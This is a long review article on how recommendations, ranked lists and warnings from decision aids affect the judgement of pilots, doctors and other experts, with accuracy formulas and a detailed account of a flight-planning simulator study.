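# How Ranked Options and Recommendations from Decision Aids Affect Expert Judgement

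## What decision aids do and how their effect is scored

A decision aid is a system that gives a person information, scores, suggestions or rankings but leaves the final decision to them. Airline pilots, doctors, judges and military staff use such systems, and for more than thirty years researchers have tested whether skilled people decide better or worse with them. The answer depends partly on what the aid shows the person. It also depends on how the effect is measured, because the same results can count as a success by one standard and a failure by another.

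An example from aviation shows the basic arrangement. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) put airline pilots five minutes into a simulated flight from Portland to Northbrook, near Chicago. A solid line of thunderstorms lay across the planned route. The cloud tops were at 37,000 feet, the aircraft could climb only to 33,000, and according to the forecast the gap between the two storm cells would close. Some of the pilots also saw a second route on the map, which the computer had worked out to avoid all turbulence and rain. They could accept it, keep the original route or develop their own.

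### What an aid can put in front of a person

The orange route is a single recommendation and a complete course of action, meaning a plan that somebody could carry out as it stands, like a treatment or a strike plan. An aid can supply much less. It can only organise information, for instance by laying winds and radar returns over the map, so that the pilot still has to work out the route. Or it can give a risk score, such as a 12% chance that a patient will deteriorate within a day, without recommending what to do about it.

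Other aids supply several options. A ranked list shows them in order, with the aid's top recommendation first. A shortlist shows only the options that passed the aid's filter, so a doctor who would have wanted one of the others has to think of it unprompted. With a critique, the person proposes a plan first and the aid then comments on it. The simplest version of the flight-planning system was close to a critique, because the pilot clicked a route onto the map and the computer returned the fuel remaining, the arrival time and the recommended altitudes for that route.

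Much of the later literature sorts these forms with a scheme from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. The scheme divides the work that a machine can take over into four stages:

1. acquiring information
2. analysing it
3. selecting a decision or action
4. carrying the action out

A system can automate each stage to a different degree. An aid that only gathers and sorts information supports the first stage, while one that merges the data into one picture supports the second. A risk score also belongs to the second stage, analysis. Recommendations, ranked lists and shortlists belong to the third, selection. A critique belongs to both the second and the third, because working out how much fuel a plan will use is analysis, while objecting to the plan or amending it is a step towards selection. The person carries out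 the fourth stage, or at least has to consent before the system does.

The third stage has a ten-level scale. At level 2 the computer offers the full set of alternatives, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, at level 4 it suggests one, and at level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. The scale does not account for the order of a list. A full list with the top-rated option first is level 2 because it includes every alternative, but someone in a hurry may treat the first option as a level 4 suggestion.

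Researchers dispute how well such schemes predict behaviour. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to the human-factors researcher Kaber, agree with him that models based on human information processing may not describe what operators do in complex systems. The stages are still useful for describing what an aid does, but researchers need experiments to find out whether a later stage brings more harm.

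### Names for what goes wrong

In *Automation*, a report to NASA on a series of laboratory studies, Skitka distinguishes two kinds of error that decision aids can lead people to make. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the aid failed to detect it. They make a commission error when they follow the aid's directive or warning without checking it against other information, or even though other information contradicts it. Both errors may result from automation bias, which Mosier, Skitka and colleagues describe in *Automation Bias* as using automated cues as a shortcut instead of searching vigilantly for information.

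More recent work on AI advice uses the term "reliance". *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Both terms describe outcomes, whereas automation bias describes how a person reaches one. A doctor who studies every scan, weighs the evidence and still accepts a wrong recommendation has over-relied on the aid without any automation bias. Deference is broader than any of these and means adopting the aid's answer in place of one's own, whether the aid is right or wrong.

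Researchers use a separate term, situation awareness, for how well a person follows what is going on: perceiving what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. In the storm case, the pilot has to see the two cells, understand that the planned route runs between them and foresee that the gap will close. If the pilot accepts a good route without doing any of this, the decision is still scored as correct. The missing awareness matters only when the weather departs from the forecast and somebody has to make a new plan.

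### Four cases and one formula

Suppose a person answers a case alone, then sees the aid's answer and makes a final decision. The person's first answer and the aid's answer can each be right or wrong, which gives four combinations. The percentages in the table come from an invented example in which the person is right 80% of the time and the aid 90%. The example also assumes that their errors are independent, meaning that an error by one makes an error by the other neither more nor less likely. Each percentage is therefore the product of two probabilities (for the first cell, 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72).

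| | Aid right | Aid wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person right at first** | Both right, 72%: the answer stands | Only the person right, 8%: switching to the aid's answer is over-reliance |
| **Person wrong at first** | Only the aid right, 18%: keeping one's own answer is under-reliance | Neither right, 2%: the error stands |

Everything the person can gain or lose by listening to the aid happens in the 18% and the 8%. Let B be the share of cases in which both are right, A the share in which only the aid is, and P the share in which only the person is. Let s be the rate at which the person switches to the aid's answer when only the aid is right, and w the rate at which the person switches when only the person is right. Then:

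joint accuracy = B + s × A + (1 − w) × P

A person who switches to the aid's answer in 70% of the cases where only the aid is right, and in 30% of the cases where only the person is right, reaches a joint accuracy of 0.72 + 0.126 + 0.056, or 90.2%. That is 0.2 points better than the aid alone. If the first switching rate, s, falls to 50% and nothing else changes, joint accuracy drops to 86.6%, which is 3.4 points below the aid but still well above the person's own 80%.

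Experimenters can measure both rates directly if they record the first answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) calls s relative AI-reliance and 1 − w relative self-reliance. It also notes that reliance cannot be inferred when the first answer and the advice agree. In those cases, a radiologist who reasoned her way to the aid's answer gives the same responses as one who would have accepted any advice.

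The overall rate at which people follow an aid is a much poorer measure. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an aid that is right in two thirds of yes-or-no cases and that people follow in two thirds of all cases. Joint accuracy can range from 33.3%, if people override only the aid's correct answers, to 100%, if they override only its mistakes.

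Real overrides can fall nearer the bad end. The AI in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) was right on 75% of trials. Participants followed correct advice or overrode wrong advice on 61.8% of trials with the plainest display and on 66.9% with the richest, so even the second group would have scored higher by always agreeing with the AI. An override was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to remove one. The richer displays raised the score because people followed the AI more often, but people became no better at telling correct advice from wrong advice.

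### Better than whom?

The formula yields two tests. The person with the aid beats the person alone when s × A is larger than w × P, meaning the aid corrects more of the person's answers than it spoils. The person with the aid beats the aid alone when (1 − w) × P is larger than (1 − s) × A, meaning the person's correct overrides outnumber the mistaken ones. In the worked example, with w at 30%, s must be above about 13% to pass the first test and above about 69% to pass the second.

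When the aid is more accurate than the person, the first test is easy to pass, since someone who copied every answer from the aid would pass it. The second test shows whether the person adds anything. Researchers call passing it complementarity, meaning that the two together do better than either alone. When the person is more accurate than the aid, the person's own score is the harder one to beat. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) derives a similar condition formally. Among cases where the final decision sides with the human against the algorithm, the algorithm must be wrong more often than right. Among cases where it sides with the algorithm against the human, the human must be wrong more often than right.

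In *Effects of Decision Type and Aid Accuracy on User Performance*, Mahoney and Houpt (2019) found that students using an aid did clearly better than students alone but worse than the aid itself. The 44 students sorted bars by length as if inspecting factory goods. On the hard version, students alone were right 75.8% of the time. The aid was set to be right 95% of the time, though the paper's discussion says 92%. With the aid, students were right 86.5% of the time when they saw its suggestion and chose for themselves, and 89.3% when they only had to agree or disagree with it.

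On the easy version, the students scored 84.8% alone, better than the aid, which was right only 80% of the time. With the aid's advice, they scored 85.3% when they chose for themselves and 82.7% when they were asked to agree or disagree with it. These differences are small relative to the statistical uncertainty, but they suggest that the same advice can raise or lower accuracy depending on the question people are asked. The mixed result with the good aid seems to be common. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, an article for general readers, describes many studies in which people improved with an aid but still did worse than the aid alone.

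Which test to use depends on the decision to be made. A hospital that must keep a doctor in charge needs to know whether the doctor does better with the aid than without it. An airport that could let a scanner clear bags unattended also needs to know how accurate the scanner is on its own. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) adds a third benchmark, the best possible combination of the information in both answers. In its worked example, someone who always knew whether to believe the person or the aid would score 98%. Someone who knew only the average accuracy of each could score at most 90%, by siding with the aid in every disagreement. Scoring higher would require knowledge of the particular case.

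### What the sum leaves out

The formula assumes that the final answer is right whenever the expert and the aid are both right, and wrong whenever they are both wrong. Both assumptions can fail. People sometimes talk themselves out of a correct answer, and a doctor whose wrong answer differs from the aid's wrong answer may go back to the chart and find the right one. The second exception cannot occur with a yes-or-no question, which has only one wrong answer. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) points out that with more options, the calculation also needs information about which wrong answers the two tend to choose.

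Ranked lists are also difficult to score. If the correct diagnosis is third on the list, the experimenter has to decide whether to count the aid as right. Scoring only the top entry gives different counts in the four cells than scoring the whole list, so a comparison between two lists means little unless the researchers say which rule they used.

The table also requires an answer from the person before they see the aid's. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* explicitly assumes that the person can make their own prediction and consults the aid before deciding. A pilot who sees the orange route as soon as the problem appears may never form an independent view. Researchers then need a baseline of results from the same people, or at least comparable ones, on the same cases without the aid.

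Independence is the most doubtful assumption. A blurred scan is hard for both the radiologist and the software, so their errors tend to coincide. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) measures this with the covariance of the two sets of errors, c, which is the share of cases in which both are wrong minus the share expected under independence. The two cells in which person and aid agree each grow by c, and the two in which they differ each shrink by c, so joint accuracy falls by c × (s − w). With c at 4 points, the worked example becomes 76% both right, 14% only the aid, 4% only the person and 6% neither. The same switching rates of 70% and 30% then give 88.6% instead of 90.2%, which is below the aid alone, and the ceiling falls from 98% to 94%. If person and aid have opposite weak spots, c is negative and these changes reverse.

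In the model in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026), two parties who are each right 80% of the time can beat their individual scores only if the correlation between their errors is below 0.8. This cut-off depends on the model's assumptions about confidence. In the four-case table, two such parties with a correlation of 0.9 still disagree in 3.2% of cases, and someone who could tell who was right would gain 1.6 percentage points. The possible gain is very small when correlation is high, but the table alone gives no cut-off at which it becomes impossible.

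### What an average can hide

Joint accuracy is an average over all cases, so it can stay steady or rise even when an aid makes people less accurate on the cases it gets wrong. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* therefore reports human accuracy separately for the cases the AI gets right and those it gets wrong. Suppose a person working alone is right 80% of the time on both kinds of case. With an aid that is right in 90% of cases, the person scores 86% where the aid is right and 26% where it is wrong. The average is still 80%, but the person has lost most of their value as a check on the aid.

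One of Skitka's experiments shows this pattern. Eighty students monitored gauges and a map through 100 events. Half the students had an aid that announced the events, but it failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction on six others. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right. The aid helped overall, since the aided students handled 88.67 events correctly on average, compared with 83.68 for the unaided group. But they missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for the unaided group, and followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. These averages imply that on the twelve events where the aid failed, the aided students were right less than half the time, while the unaided students were almost always right. The participants were undergraduates doing a simple task, so the size of the effect may be different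 in a cockpit.

The average also gives every mistake equal weight. An aid's failures may be concentrated in unusual situations that its designers did not foresee, a weakness called brittleness. The flight-planning computer, for example, treated weather forecasts as certain. Suppose that in the worked example a mistake would be disastrous in 10 of every 1,000 cases, and that the aid is wrong in all ten. The unaided person makes 200 mistakes per 1,000 cases, two of them disastrous. With the aid, at the switching rates of 70% and 30%, the total falls to 98, but the expected number of disasters rises to 4.4. If a disaster does more harm than about 44 ordinary mistakes, the aid does more harm than good, even though it halves the number of mistakes.

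## What theory predicts about following advice

The joint-accuracy formula takes the two switching rates as given. Four bodies of theory try to explain why a person gives up an answer in one case and keeps it in another. They differ in their predictions and in when they count deferring as a mistake.

### Combining two imperfect sources

Signal detection theory dates from the 1940s and describes yes-or-no judgements on uncertain evidence, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. It represents the evidence in each case as a single number. Scans with a tumour tend to produce higher numbers than scans without one, but the two ranges overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, so a person with a d′ of zero is guessing. The person answers yes whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more tumours but produces more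 false alarms.

An ideal combiner of two independent sources has a sensitivity of

combined d′ = √(person's d′² + aid's d′²)

A radiologist with a d′ of 1.5 and an aid with a d′ of 2.0 could therefore reach 2.5 together. If half the scans show a tumour and both kinds of mistake matter equally, the pair would classify 89% of scans correctly, compared with 77% for the radiologist alone and 84% for the aid alone.

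The formula assumes that the aid shows how strong its evidence is. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculated the best performance possible with an aid that says only yes or no. Subtracting 0.3 × person's d′ × aid's d′ under the square root closely approximates their result, and gives the radiologist and the aid a combined d′ of about 2.3, or 87% correct. The gain is largest when the person and the aid are about equally good. A person with a d′ of 1 and a yes-or-no aid with a d′ of 2 can reach 2.06 at best, which is barely better than the aid alone.

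To get near the ceiling, the person has to move the threshold after each piece of advice. According to *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to a recent experiment, the ideal threshold lies at ln((1 − p)/p) ÷ d′ from the neutral point, where p is the probability of a signal given the aid's answer and d′ is the person's own sensitivity. In the radiologist's case p is 0.84 after an alarm and 0.16 without one, so her threshold should drop by 1.1 standard deviations after an alarm and rise by 1.1 without one. She then confirms 97% of the tumours that the aid flags, but she also accepts 64% of its false alarms, although alone she would call only 23% of healthy scans positive. Someone who combines the aid's answers with their own judgement perfectly will therefore often over-rely on the aid, so a high rate of over-reliance does not prove that a person weighs advice badly.

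The alarm has a threshold too, and designers usually set it to give the best balance of detections and false alarms for the alarm alone. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled the alarm and the human monitor as one system and showed that this setting is not the best for the two together. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, take the analysis to mean that the pair may beat the unaided person only when false alarms are fairly rare. In their own experiments, however, student pilots did a steering task while a 75% reliable alert signalled traffic conflicts. When the alert produced four false alarms for every miss, pilots complied with it less than when the two errors were equally common, yet they detected conflicts more accurately and steered better. If an alert seldom misses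 a conflict, the pilot can ignore the traffic display while the alert is silent.

People shift their thresholds in the right direction, but usually too little. In the experiments that Meyer and Kuchar review, people gave too little weight to good aids and too much to worthless ones. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017), participants judged whether images of random dots were mostly orange or mostly blue, with an aid that was right 93% of the time. In three experiments, the aid raised their sensitivity by about half a unit but left it about one unit below the ideal. On average, participants would have done better by letting whichever was more accurate, usually the aid, decide every case. In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), an experiment with 127 people, participants fell furthest short of the ideal with the most reliable aid and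 on the hardest task, where advice is most useful.

People can combine judgements well when no decision aid is involved. Sorkin (2002), in *Assessing and Improving Team Decision Making*, reports that people gave close to ideal weights to estimates from simulated teammates. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* found that pairs of people were much more efficient than one person with an aid. The difficulty seems to lie in how people treat an aid. Researchers can measure this with signal detection theory, but the theory does not explain it.

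The shifts in threshold are also weak support for the theory because, as Bartlett and McCarley point out, any strategy that makes people tend to agree with the aid would produce them. A change in the person's own sensitivity caused by the aid would be more damaging to the theory, because the formula treats sensitivity as fixed. Meyer and Kuchar cite possible evidence of this from an experiment in which people seemed to discriminate differently when an alert was present, perhaps because they looked more carefully.

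### When checking is worth its cost

Looking carefully takes time that the person could spend on something else. A check pays only if

error rate × loss per error × chance of catching the error > cost of the check

Suppose an aid is wrong in 2% of cases and each uncaught error costs 100. A check catches 80% of errors and costs 2. The expected gain from a check is 0.02 × 100 × 0.8 = 1.6, which is less than it costs. Over 1,000 cases, an operator who never checks loses 2,000 through 20 errors, while one who always checks loses 2,400, made up of 2,000 for the checks and 400 for the four errors they miss. A rational operator will therefore not check, and will eventually accept an error that a check would probably have caught.

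That operator may well be accused of complacency after an accident. Human-factors researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that a missed failure does not justify the accusation, because even someone who divides their attention perfectly among several displays will miss some events. Critics have to show that the operator checked less often than the best strategy required. With the numbers above, never checking becomes complacent once the error rate exceeds 2.5% or the loss exceeds 125.

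Even when the overall error rate justifies skipping most checks, some cases can still need one. If the aid is wrong in 10% of cases with an unusual feature that the operator can easily spot, a check in those cases gains 8 on average and loses 2. Skipping it is complacent, even if skipping checks in ordinary cases is sensible. It also matters who bears the loss. A nurse who spends her own time on every check, while the patient is harmed by the errors, may check often enough for her own interests but far too seldom for the patient's. And if the manufacturer claims an error rate of 2% when the true rate is 5%, the operator's mistake is a false belief about the aid, which calls for a different remedy.

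Researchers also need a defensible model of the best strategy. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates one for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks is automated. In that model, the best way to distribute attention doesn't depend on how reliable the automation is, whereas the simple formula justifies fewer checks as the error rate falls. An operator could therefore count as complacent under one standard but not the other.

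If people weigh the time and effort of checking advice against the benefit, they should check more when errors are common, stakes are high and checking is easy. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) cites an earlier review consistent with this, in which undue trust became more likely as the automation became harder to verify. This account does not easily explain why some people follow advice after seeing evidence against it, since they have already made the effort to check and then ignored the result.

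### A shortcut or misplaced trust

In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey published a model in which complacency and automation bias are overlapping results of one process centred on attention. How much attention a person gives the raw information depends on the system's reliability, the other demands on the person and the person's attitudes. A person who gives it less attention cross-checks less and loses some situation awareness. This does no harm as long as the aid is right, and the uneventful experience makes the person even less inclined to check. Noticing a failure makes the person more inclined to check. The model therefore predicts that the first failure after a long run of good advice will be especially dangerous. If people checked as much after a thousand correct recommendations as after ten, this part of the model would be wrong.

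Automation bias also occurs when people have only one task, such as reading an electrocardiogram, so competing tasks cannot be the whole explanation. Romeo and Conti attribute the bias partly to limits on attention and working memory and partly to a general tendency to save mental effort.

In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) distinguish two explanations in the literature for why people follow an aid. The shortcut account, which comes from Mosier and Skitka's work, is that people want to avoid the effort of looking further. The trust account is that they believe the aid is more competent than it is. Parasuraman and Manzey are harder to classify because they give attention the central role but also attribute complacency and automation bias to excessive trust.

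The explanations predict different results when the contrary evidence is in plain view. If people follow the aid only to save effort, most of the errors should disappear, because checking the evidence now takes little effort. If they trust the aid too much, the errors should persist. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which people never consult the evidence, from strong automation bias, in which they take it in and still follow the aid. Their example of the strong form is an experiment in which pathologists gave up correct estimates for the aid's wrong ones.

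Jovchevski and colleagues argue that whether trust is excessive depends on how well the system performs, however confident the user feels. This answers the objection that the pathologists may have been unsure of themselves, and that it is rational for an unsure person to defer to a good system. In their example, a loan officer tentatively judges an applicant creditworthy but defers to a scoring system's high-risk label because the system has usually been right. The officer does this despite knowing that the system learned from data with too few gig workers like the applicant. They also cite a trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024). Among players who had judged a partner very likely to let them down, 6% cooperated without advice, compared with 44% of those who received advice to cooperate labelled as coming from an AI. Advice labelled as an expert's had no significant effect.

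The game shows that people will act against a firm judgement of their own, but not that they deferred too much, which depends on how accurate the advice was. The same problem weakens the argument based on the pathologists, because even the ideal radiologist accepted most of the aid's false alarms. To demonstrate excessive trust, researchers must show that people defer more often than the aid's accuracy warrants, or that they ignore a specific reason to doubt the aid in the case at hand. The loan officer meets the second condition, and would do so even if the applicant later defaulted.

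Both explanations may be right under different conditions. Early work by Skitka's group, as recounted by Jovchevski and colleagues, found that a belief in the superiority of computers strongly predicted compliance when all the contrary data were easy to see. When people had to work to get the data, vigilance and effort mattered more. Putting the evidence on the same screen as the recommendation should therefore help people who are saving effort, but do little for people who believe computers are superior.

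### How experts find an option

These three accounts start with an answer to accept or reject, but in much expert work somebody first has to come up with a plan. The psychologist Gary Klein, who studied fireground commanders in the 1980s, concluded that they seldom compare options side by side. In his recognition-primed decision model, an expert recognises a situation as a familiar kind, and this brings to mind a typical action and expectations about what will happen next. The expert imagines carrying out the action, adjusts it if there is a problem, and moves on to another only if the problem cannot be fixed. For example, a pilot facing a line of storms might think of passing to the south, picture the flight, realise that fuel will be short and add a stop.

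A ranked list supplies actions but not recognition of the situation. This can help in an unfamiliar situation, where experience provides no answer or the wrong one. But a pilot who takes a route from a list may not form the expectations that recognition produces, and so may be less likely to notice when something unexpected happens. The list also encourages people to compare options, which takes time and, if Klein is right, is rarely necessary for skilled people. His model implies that lists should help novices more than experts, and should help experts mainly with unusual cases.

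The model also gives some reason to expect that experts will resist bad advice. If they can mentally test somebody else's plan as well as their own, they should reject a flawed recommendation just as they reject a poor first idea. This prediction would be wrong if experts often accepted plans with flaws that they avoid when working alone. The model itself would be in doubt if unaided experts routinely compared several options before acting, or if their first ideas were no better than their later ones.

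The mental test might fail for several reasons, one of which is anchoring, where judgements stay too close to a starting point. A person may adjust too little from the first figure they see, or may look mainly for evidence that supports it. Suppose a doctor who would have put a patient's risk at 30% sees the aid's figure of 60% and settles on 45%. This need not be anchoring, because averaging two equally good, independent estimates is sensible. A better test for anchoring is to vary whether the advice comes before or after the evidence. Someone who combined the advice and evidence ideally would reach the same conclusion either way, but anchoring predicts that advice has more influence when it comes first.

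For simple detection tasks, Bartlett and McCarley cite a 2006 study by Wiegmann and colleagues in which people depended on an aid to a similar degree whether its advice came earlier or later. Early advice may matter more when people have to search for a plan. In Klein's account, experts stop searching at the first workable option, so a plausible recommendation shown at the start can end the search before they think of anything else.

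### Bainbridge's ironies

In all these accounts the person contributes some judgement of their own. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial process control, argued in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that automation erodes this contribution. Designers automate what they can because they regard the operator as unreliable, then leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. The online essay *Attention-Boosting Protocols* quotes her paper as saying that spotting rare abnormalities over a long period is "impossible even for a highly motivated human being". Taking over requires skills that fade without practice, and the operator needs them just when conditions are abnormal.

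Her point about checking applies to decision aids. If a computer does the job because it can weigh more factors than a person can, and faster, the person cannot check its decisions in detail as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable. The argument is much weaker where an answer is easy to verify once found, or where people regularly work enough cases unaided to stay in practice.

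In the earlier examples, if the radiologist's own sensitivity falls from 1.5 to 0.5, the best she and the aid can achieve together falls from 2.5 to 2.06, barely above the aid's 2.0. If the operator's chance of catching an error falls from 80% to 40%, checking is worthwhile only when the aid is wrong more than 5% of the time, instead of 2.5%. An operator who responds rationally will therefore check less and get even less practice.

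## Simulator experiments in which the aid proposes a plan

The storm on the way to Northbrook was the first of four cases in the flight-planning experiment. Layton and colleagues recruited thirty male pilots from eight major airlines, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. They randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions of the program and recorded which displays each pilot opened, what he said while working and which route he chose.

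Ten pilots had only a tool for sketching a route by clicking on waypoints, the navigational points that aircraft fly between. Another ten could also set limits on turbulence and precipitation and have the computer find the shortest route within those limits. The remaining ten had both tools, and as soon as each case opened, the computer also showed them a suggested route based on the strictest limits, no turbulence and no precipitation.

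After about an hour and a half of training, all thirty pilots worked through the same four cases in the same order.

| Number of pilots out of ten who... | Sketching only | Route on request | Automatic suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: chose the computer's route, which was sound | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Case 2: chose a slower route to the south | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Case 3: chose the computer's eastern route, which was poor | 1 | 3 | 4 |
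| Case 4: chose the northern route, a matter of judgement | 5 | 5 | 7 |

### When the suggestion was sound

In Case 1 all thirty pilots flew north of the storm, but six of the ten who could only sketch routes stayed farther from it than the computer's route did. Layton and colleagues attribute this to how the sketching tool works. A pilot who builds a route one leg at a time must decide at a waypoint whether to continue past the storm or start turning towards the destination. To decide, he zooms in, sees that the turn passes close to the forecast storm, and considers what would happen if the forecast were wrong. Most of the pilots with a computer-generated route looked at the whole route on a national map and judged it acceptable.

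The extra caution had no benefit here, since all the routes were reasonable. Two of the sketching pilots also left the original route later than they should have, which wasted fuel. But the program had clearly changed what the pilots thought about. The researchers had expected that, in general, automatic suggestions would make pilots think less about uncertainty, but they did not foresee this effect in this scenario. They admit that they had overlooked the uncertain forecast, much as the pilots had.

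Case 2, a flight from Oakland to Joliet, showed the benefit of a suggestion. The winds favored a northern detour, with tailwinds to the north and headwinds to the south, but the southern detour was tempting because the storm cell on that side looked smaller. The four sketching pilots who went south used about 3% more fuel and arrived about eight minutes later. Most of the sketching group had considered the better option, since eight of the ten drew routes on both sides of the storm. Three of them never opened the wind display.

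Seven of the ten pilots who could request a route did not open the wind display either, but nine of the ten still went north. Most of them therefore made the right choice without seeing the information that explained it. Their situation awareness was no better than that of the sketching pilots, and a change in the winds could have surprised them.

### The poor suggestion

Case 3 was a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio through thunderstorms scattered over a large area. One storm on the planned route reached 43,000 feet, 10,000 feet above the aircraft's ceiling. Under the strictest limits, the computer proposed an eastern route between two large, severe storm cells. If the pilot allowed light turbulence and light precipitation, it proposed a western route, which the researchers considered much better.

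The eastern route met the strict limits only because the program treated the forecast as certain. Summer thunderstorms in Texas are volatile, and the two cells could have grown and merged. A request for the smoothest possible flight therefore produced the riskier route.

One sketching pilot chose the eastern route, compared with three of the pilots who could request a route and four of those who received a suggestion automatically. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a NASA report on the experiment, Smith, McCoy and colleagues describe this difference as one design causing four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. The sketching pilots also had problems. One made six attempts before he settled on a route, and another flew east around the entire storm system, which took 24% more fuel than the western route.

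The pilots given an automatic suggestion chose the poor plan most often, but they also explored the most. Nine of the ten worked out routes on both sides of the weather in detail, compared with five of the sketching pilots and three of those who could request a route. This suggests that the four who chose the poor plan did not simply do what the computer told them.

One pilot's session shows how this could happen. He compared the suggested eastern route with the original route before looking at the weather. He then sketched a western route but found that the forecast showed moderate turbulence up to 29,000 feet over the last third of the flight, so he dropped it and accepted the eastern one. In an interview afterwards, he said that he would prefer the western route.

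Several pilots in his group similarly rejected the alternative on a single criterion and then fell back on the computer's suggestion, without asking what would happen on that route if the forecast was wrong. Turbulence was also a misleading criterion, because the computer had selected the eastern route for having none in the forecast, so a pilot who compared the routes on forecast turbulence alone was bound to favour it.

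The turbulence did not necessarily rule out the western route either. One pilot in the on-request group found moderate turbulence on the western route he had sketched, so he raised the altitude of that leg and kept the route. Klein's model predicts this kind of repair. Pilots may be less willing to repair a route when the screen already shows a finished alternative, although the experiment did not test this explanation directly.

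Layton and colleagues object to "overreliance" as an explanation for these choices. The four pilots did over-rely on the aid, but the word describes only the outcome and is of little help to a designer. Someone who blamed laziness might require pilots to examine an alternative before accepting a suggestion, but these pilots had already done that.

Having pilots do all the planning themselves does not reliably prevent poor choices. The one sketching pilot who took the eastern route chose each waypoint by looking only at the storms near it, and never compared the two sides of the weather system. He too said afterwards that the western route was clearly preferable. Planning one leg at a time had made sketching pilots more careful in Case 1, but in Case 3 it led this pilot to the same poor route that the computer proposed.

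Case 4, a flight from Albuquerque to New Orleans, had no clearly right answer. There was a single storm near Dallas. The southern route took three minutes longer than the northern one and used 368 pounds (about 2%) more fuel. However, the storm was moving north-east, and pilots usually prefer to pass upwind of a thunderstorm. Ten of the thirty pilots thought the greater margin to the south was worth the extra time and fuel. Slightly more pilots went north when the computer suggested it, but the difference could easily be chance. If the difference is real, the suggestion moved pilots towards the kind of short route the program favours rather than correcting a mistake, since experienced pilots disagree about which route is better.

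### Four pilots against one

The result of Case 3 is less certain than the percentages suggest. Four pilots out of ten is compatible with a true rate between about 12% and 74%, and one out of ten with a rate between under 1% and about 45%. Layton and colleagues report no significance test for the routes chosen in this case. Applying the chi-square test they used for the first two cases gives a p-value of about 0.30, so if the three versions had no effect, chance would still produce differences at least this large about three times in ten.

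The benefit in Case 2 also rests on four pilots, although the p-value there is just under 0.05. The evidence is much stronger in Case 1, where eighteen of the other twenty pilots chose the computer's route, compared with two sketching pilots. The experiment therefore shows fairly convincingly that a computer-generated plan changes which plan pilots choose, but it does not establish how often a bad suggestion leads pilots to choose badly when they would otherwise have chosen well.

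Judging whether the automatic version was worth having would take more than exact percentages. Taken at face value, the percentages mean that it spared four pilots in ten an eight-minute detour in Case 2 and sent an additional three in ten between the storm cells in Case 3. If situations like Case 2 were a hundred times as common as situations like Case 3, the automatic version would save about 18 hours of flying for every additional poor route. Whether the time saved justifies the poor route depends on how often a gap between storm cells closes and whether the crew can still turn away when it does.

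The harm is worth taking seriously despite the small numbers, mainly because the recorded sessions show how it came about. There is also some further support from a second profession. Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993), in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan and follow flights from the ground. Smith et al. (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, reported on the dispatchers together with thirty pilots, apparently the same thirty as before. They conclude that showing people a suggestion while they are still working out the problem affects how they assess the situation as well as how they compare solutions. A poor suggestion could strongly influence people to make a poor decision.

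This matters because designers usually deal with brittleness by leaving the final decision to an expert. Smith et al. point out that brittleness can come from unforeseen situations, but also from designers who misjudge how their system will behave, make a mistake in building it, or knowingly use a model that is too simple because a better one would cost too much. An expert can compensate for all of these, but only if the expert's view of the situation stays independent of the system's. The dispatchers' results add less evidence than a fully independent study would, because they used the same software in an identical experiment. A different set of storms might have produced a larger effect or none.

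Dispatchers now work with a route-planning program called Flyways, which, according to the magazine Aerospace America, uses their acceptances and rejections to improve its recommendations. When a dispatcher rejects a suggestion, the program prompts the dispatcher for a reason. If dispatchers sometimes accept a poor route, as the pilots did in Case 3, the program will count the route as a success and may become more likely to suggest similar ones.

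Layton and colleagues propose two changes to the design. The computer could show the best route on each side of a storm, so that the pilot must look at the weather to choose between them. It could also warn the pilot about a route that passes close to a developing storm, or withhold the suggestion. They did not test either idea, and they caution that pilots might fixate on the routes shown and miss a better one the computer had not found. The pilots liked the program, and one said approvingly that "It's like delegating responsibility", but the researchers were worried about this kind of delegation.

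### Warnings and commands

A pilot needs several minutes to evaluate a route. Pilots must respond to a warning much faster, but they can often check it with a glance at other instruments. If the effort of checking were the only problem, false warnings should do little harm to professionals.

Mosier, Skitka and their colleagues studied airline pilots in a simulator. During one flight, the automated display reported an engine fire while the other engine instruments showed normal readings. The pilots shut the engine down anyway. When they later explained the decision, many remembered other signs of fire that had not been present. In a follow-up experiment, two-person crews were no less prone to such errors than pilots flying alone. Neither training about automation bias nor prompts on the display to verify automated information made a significant difference.

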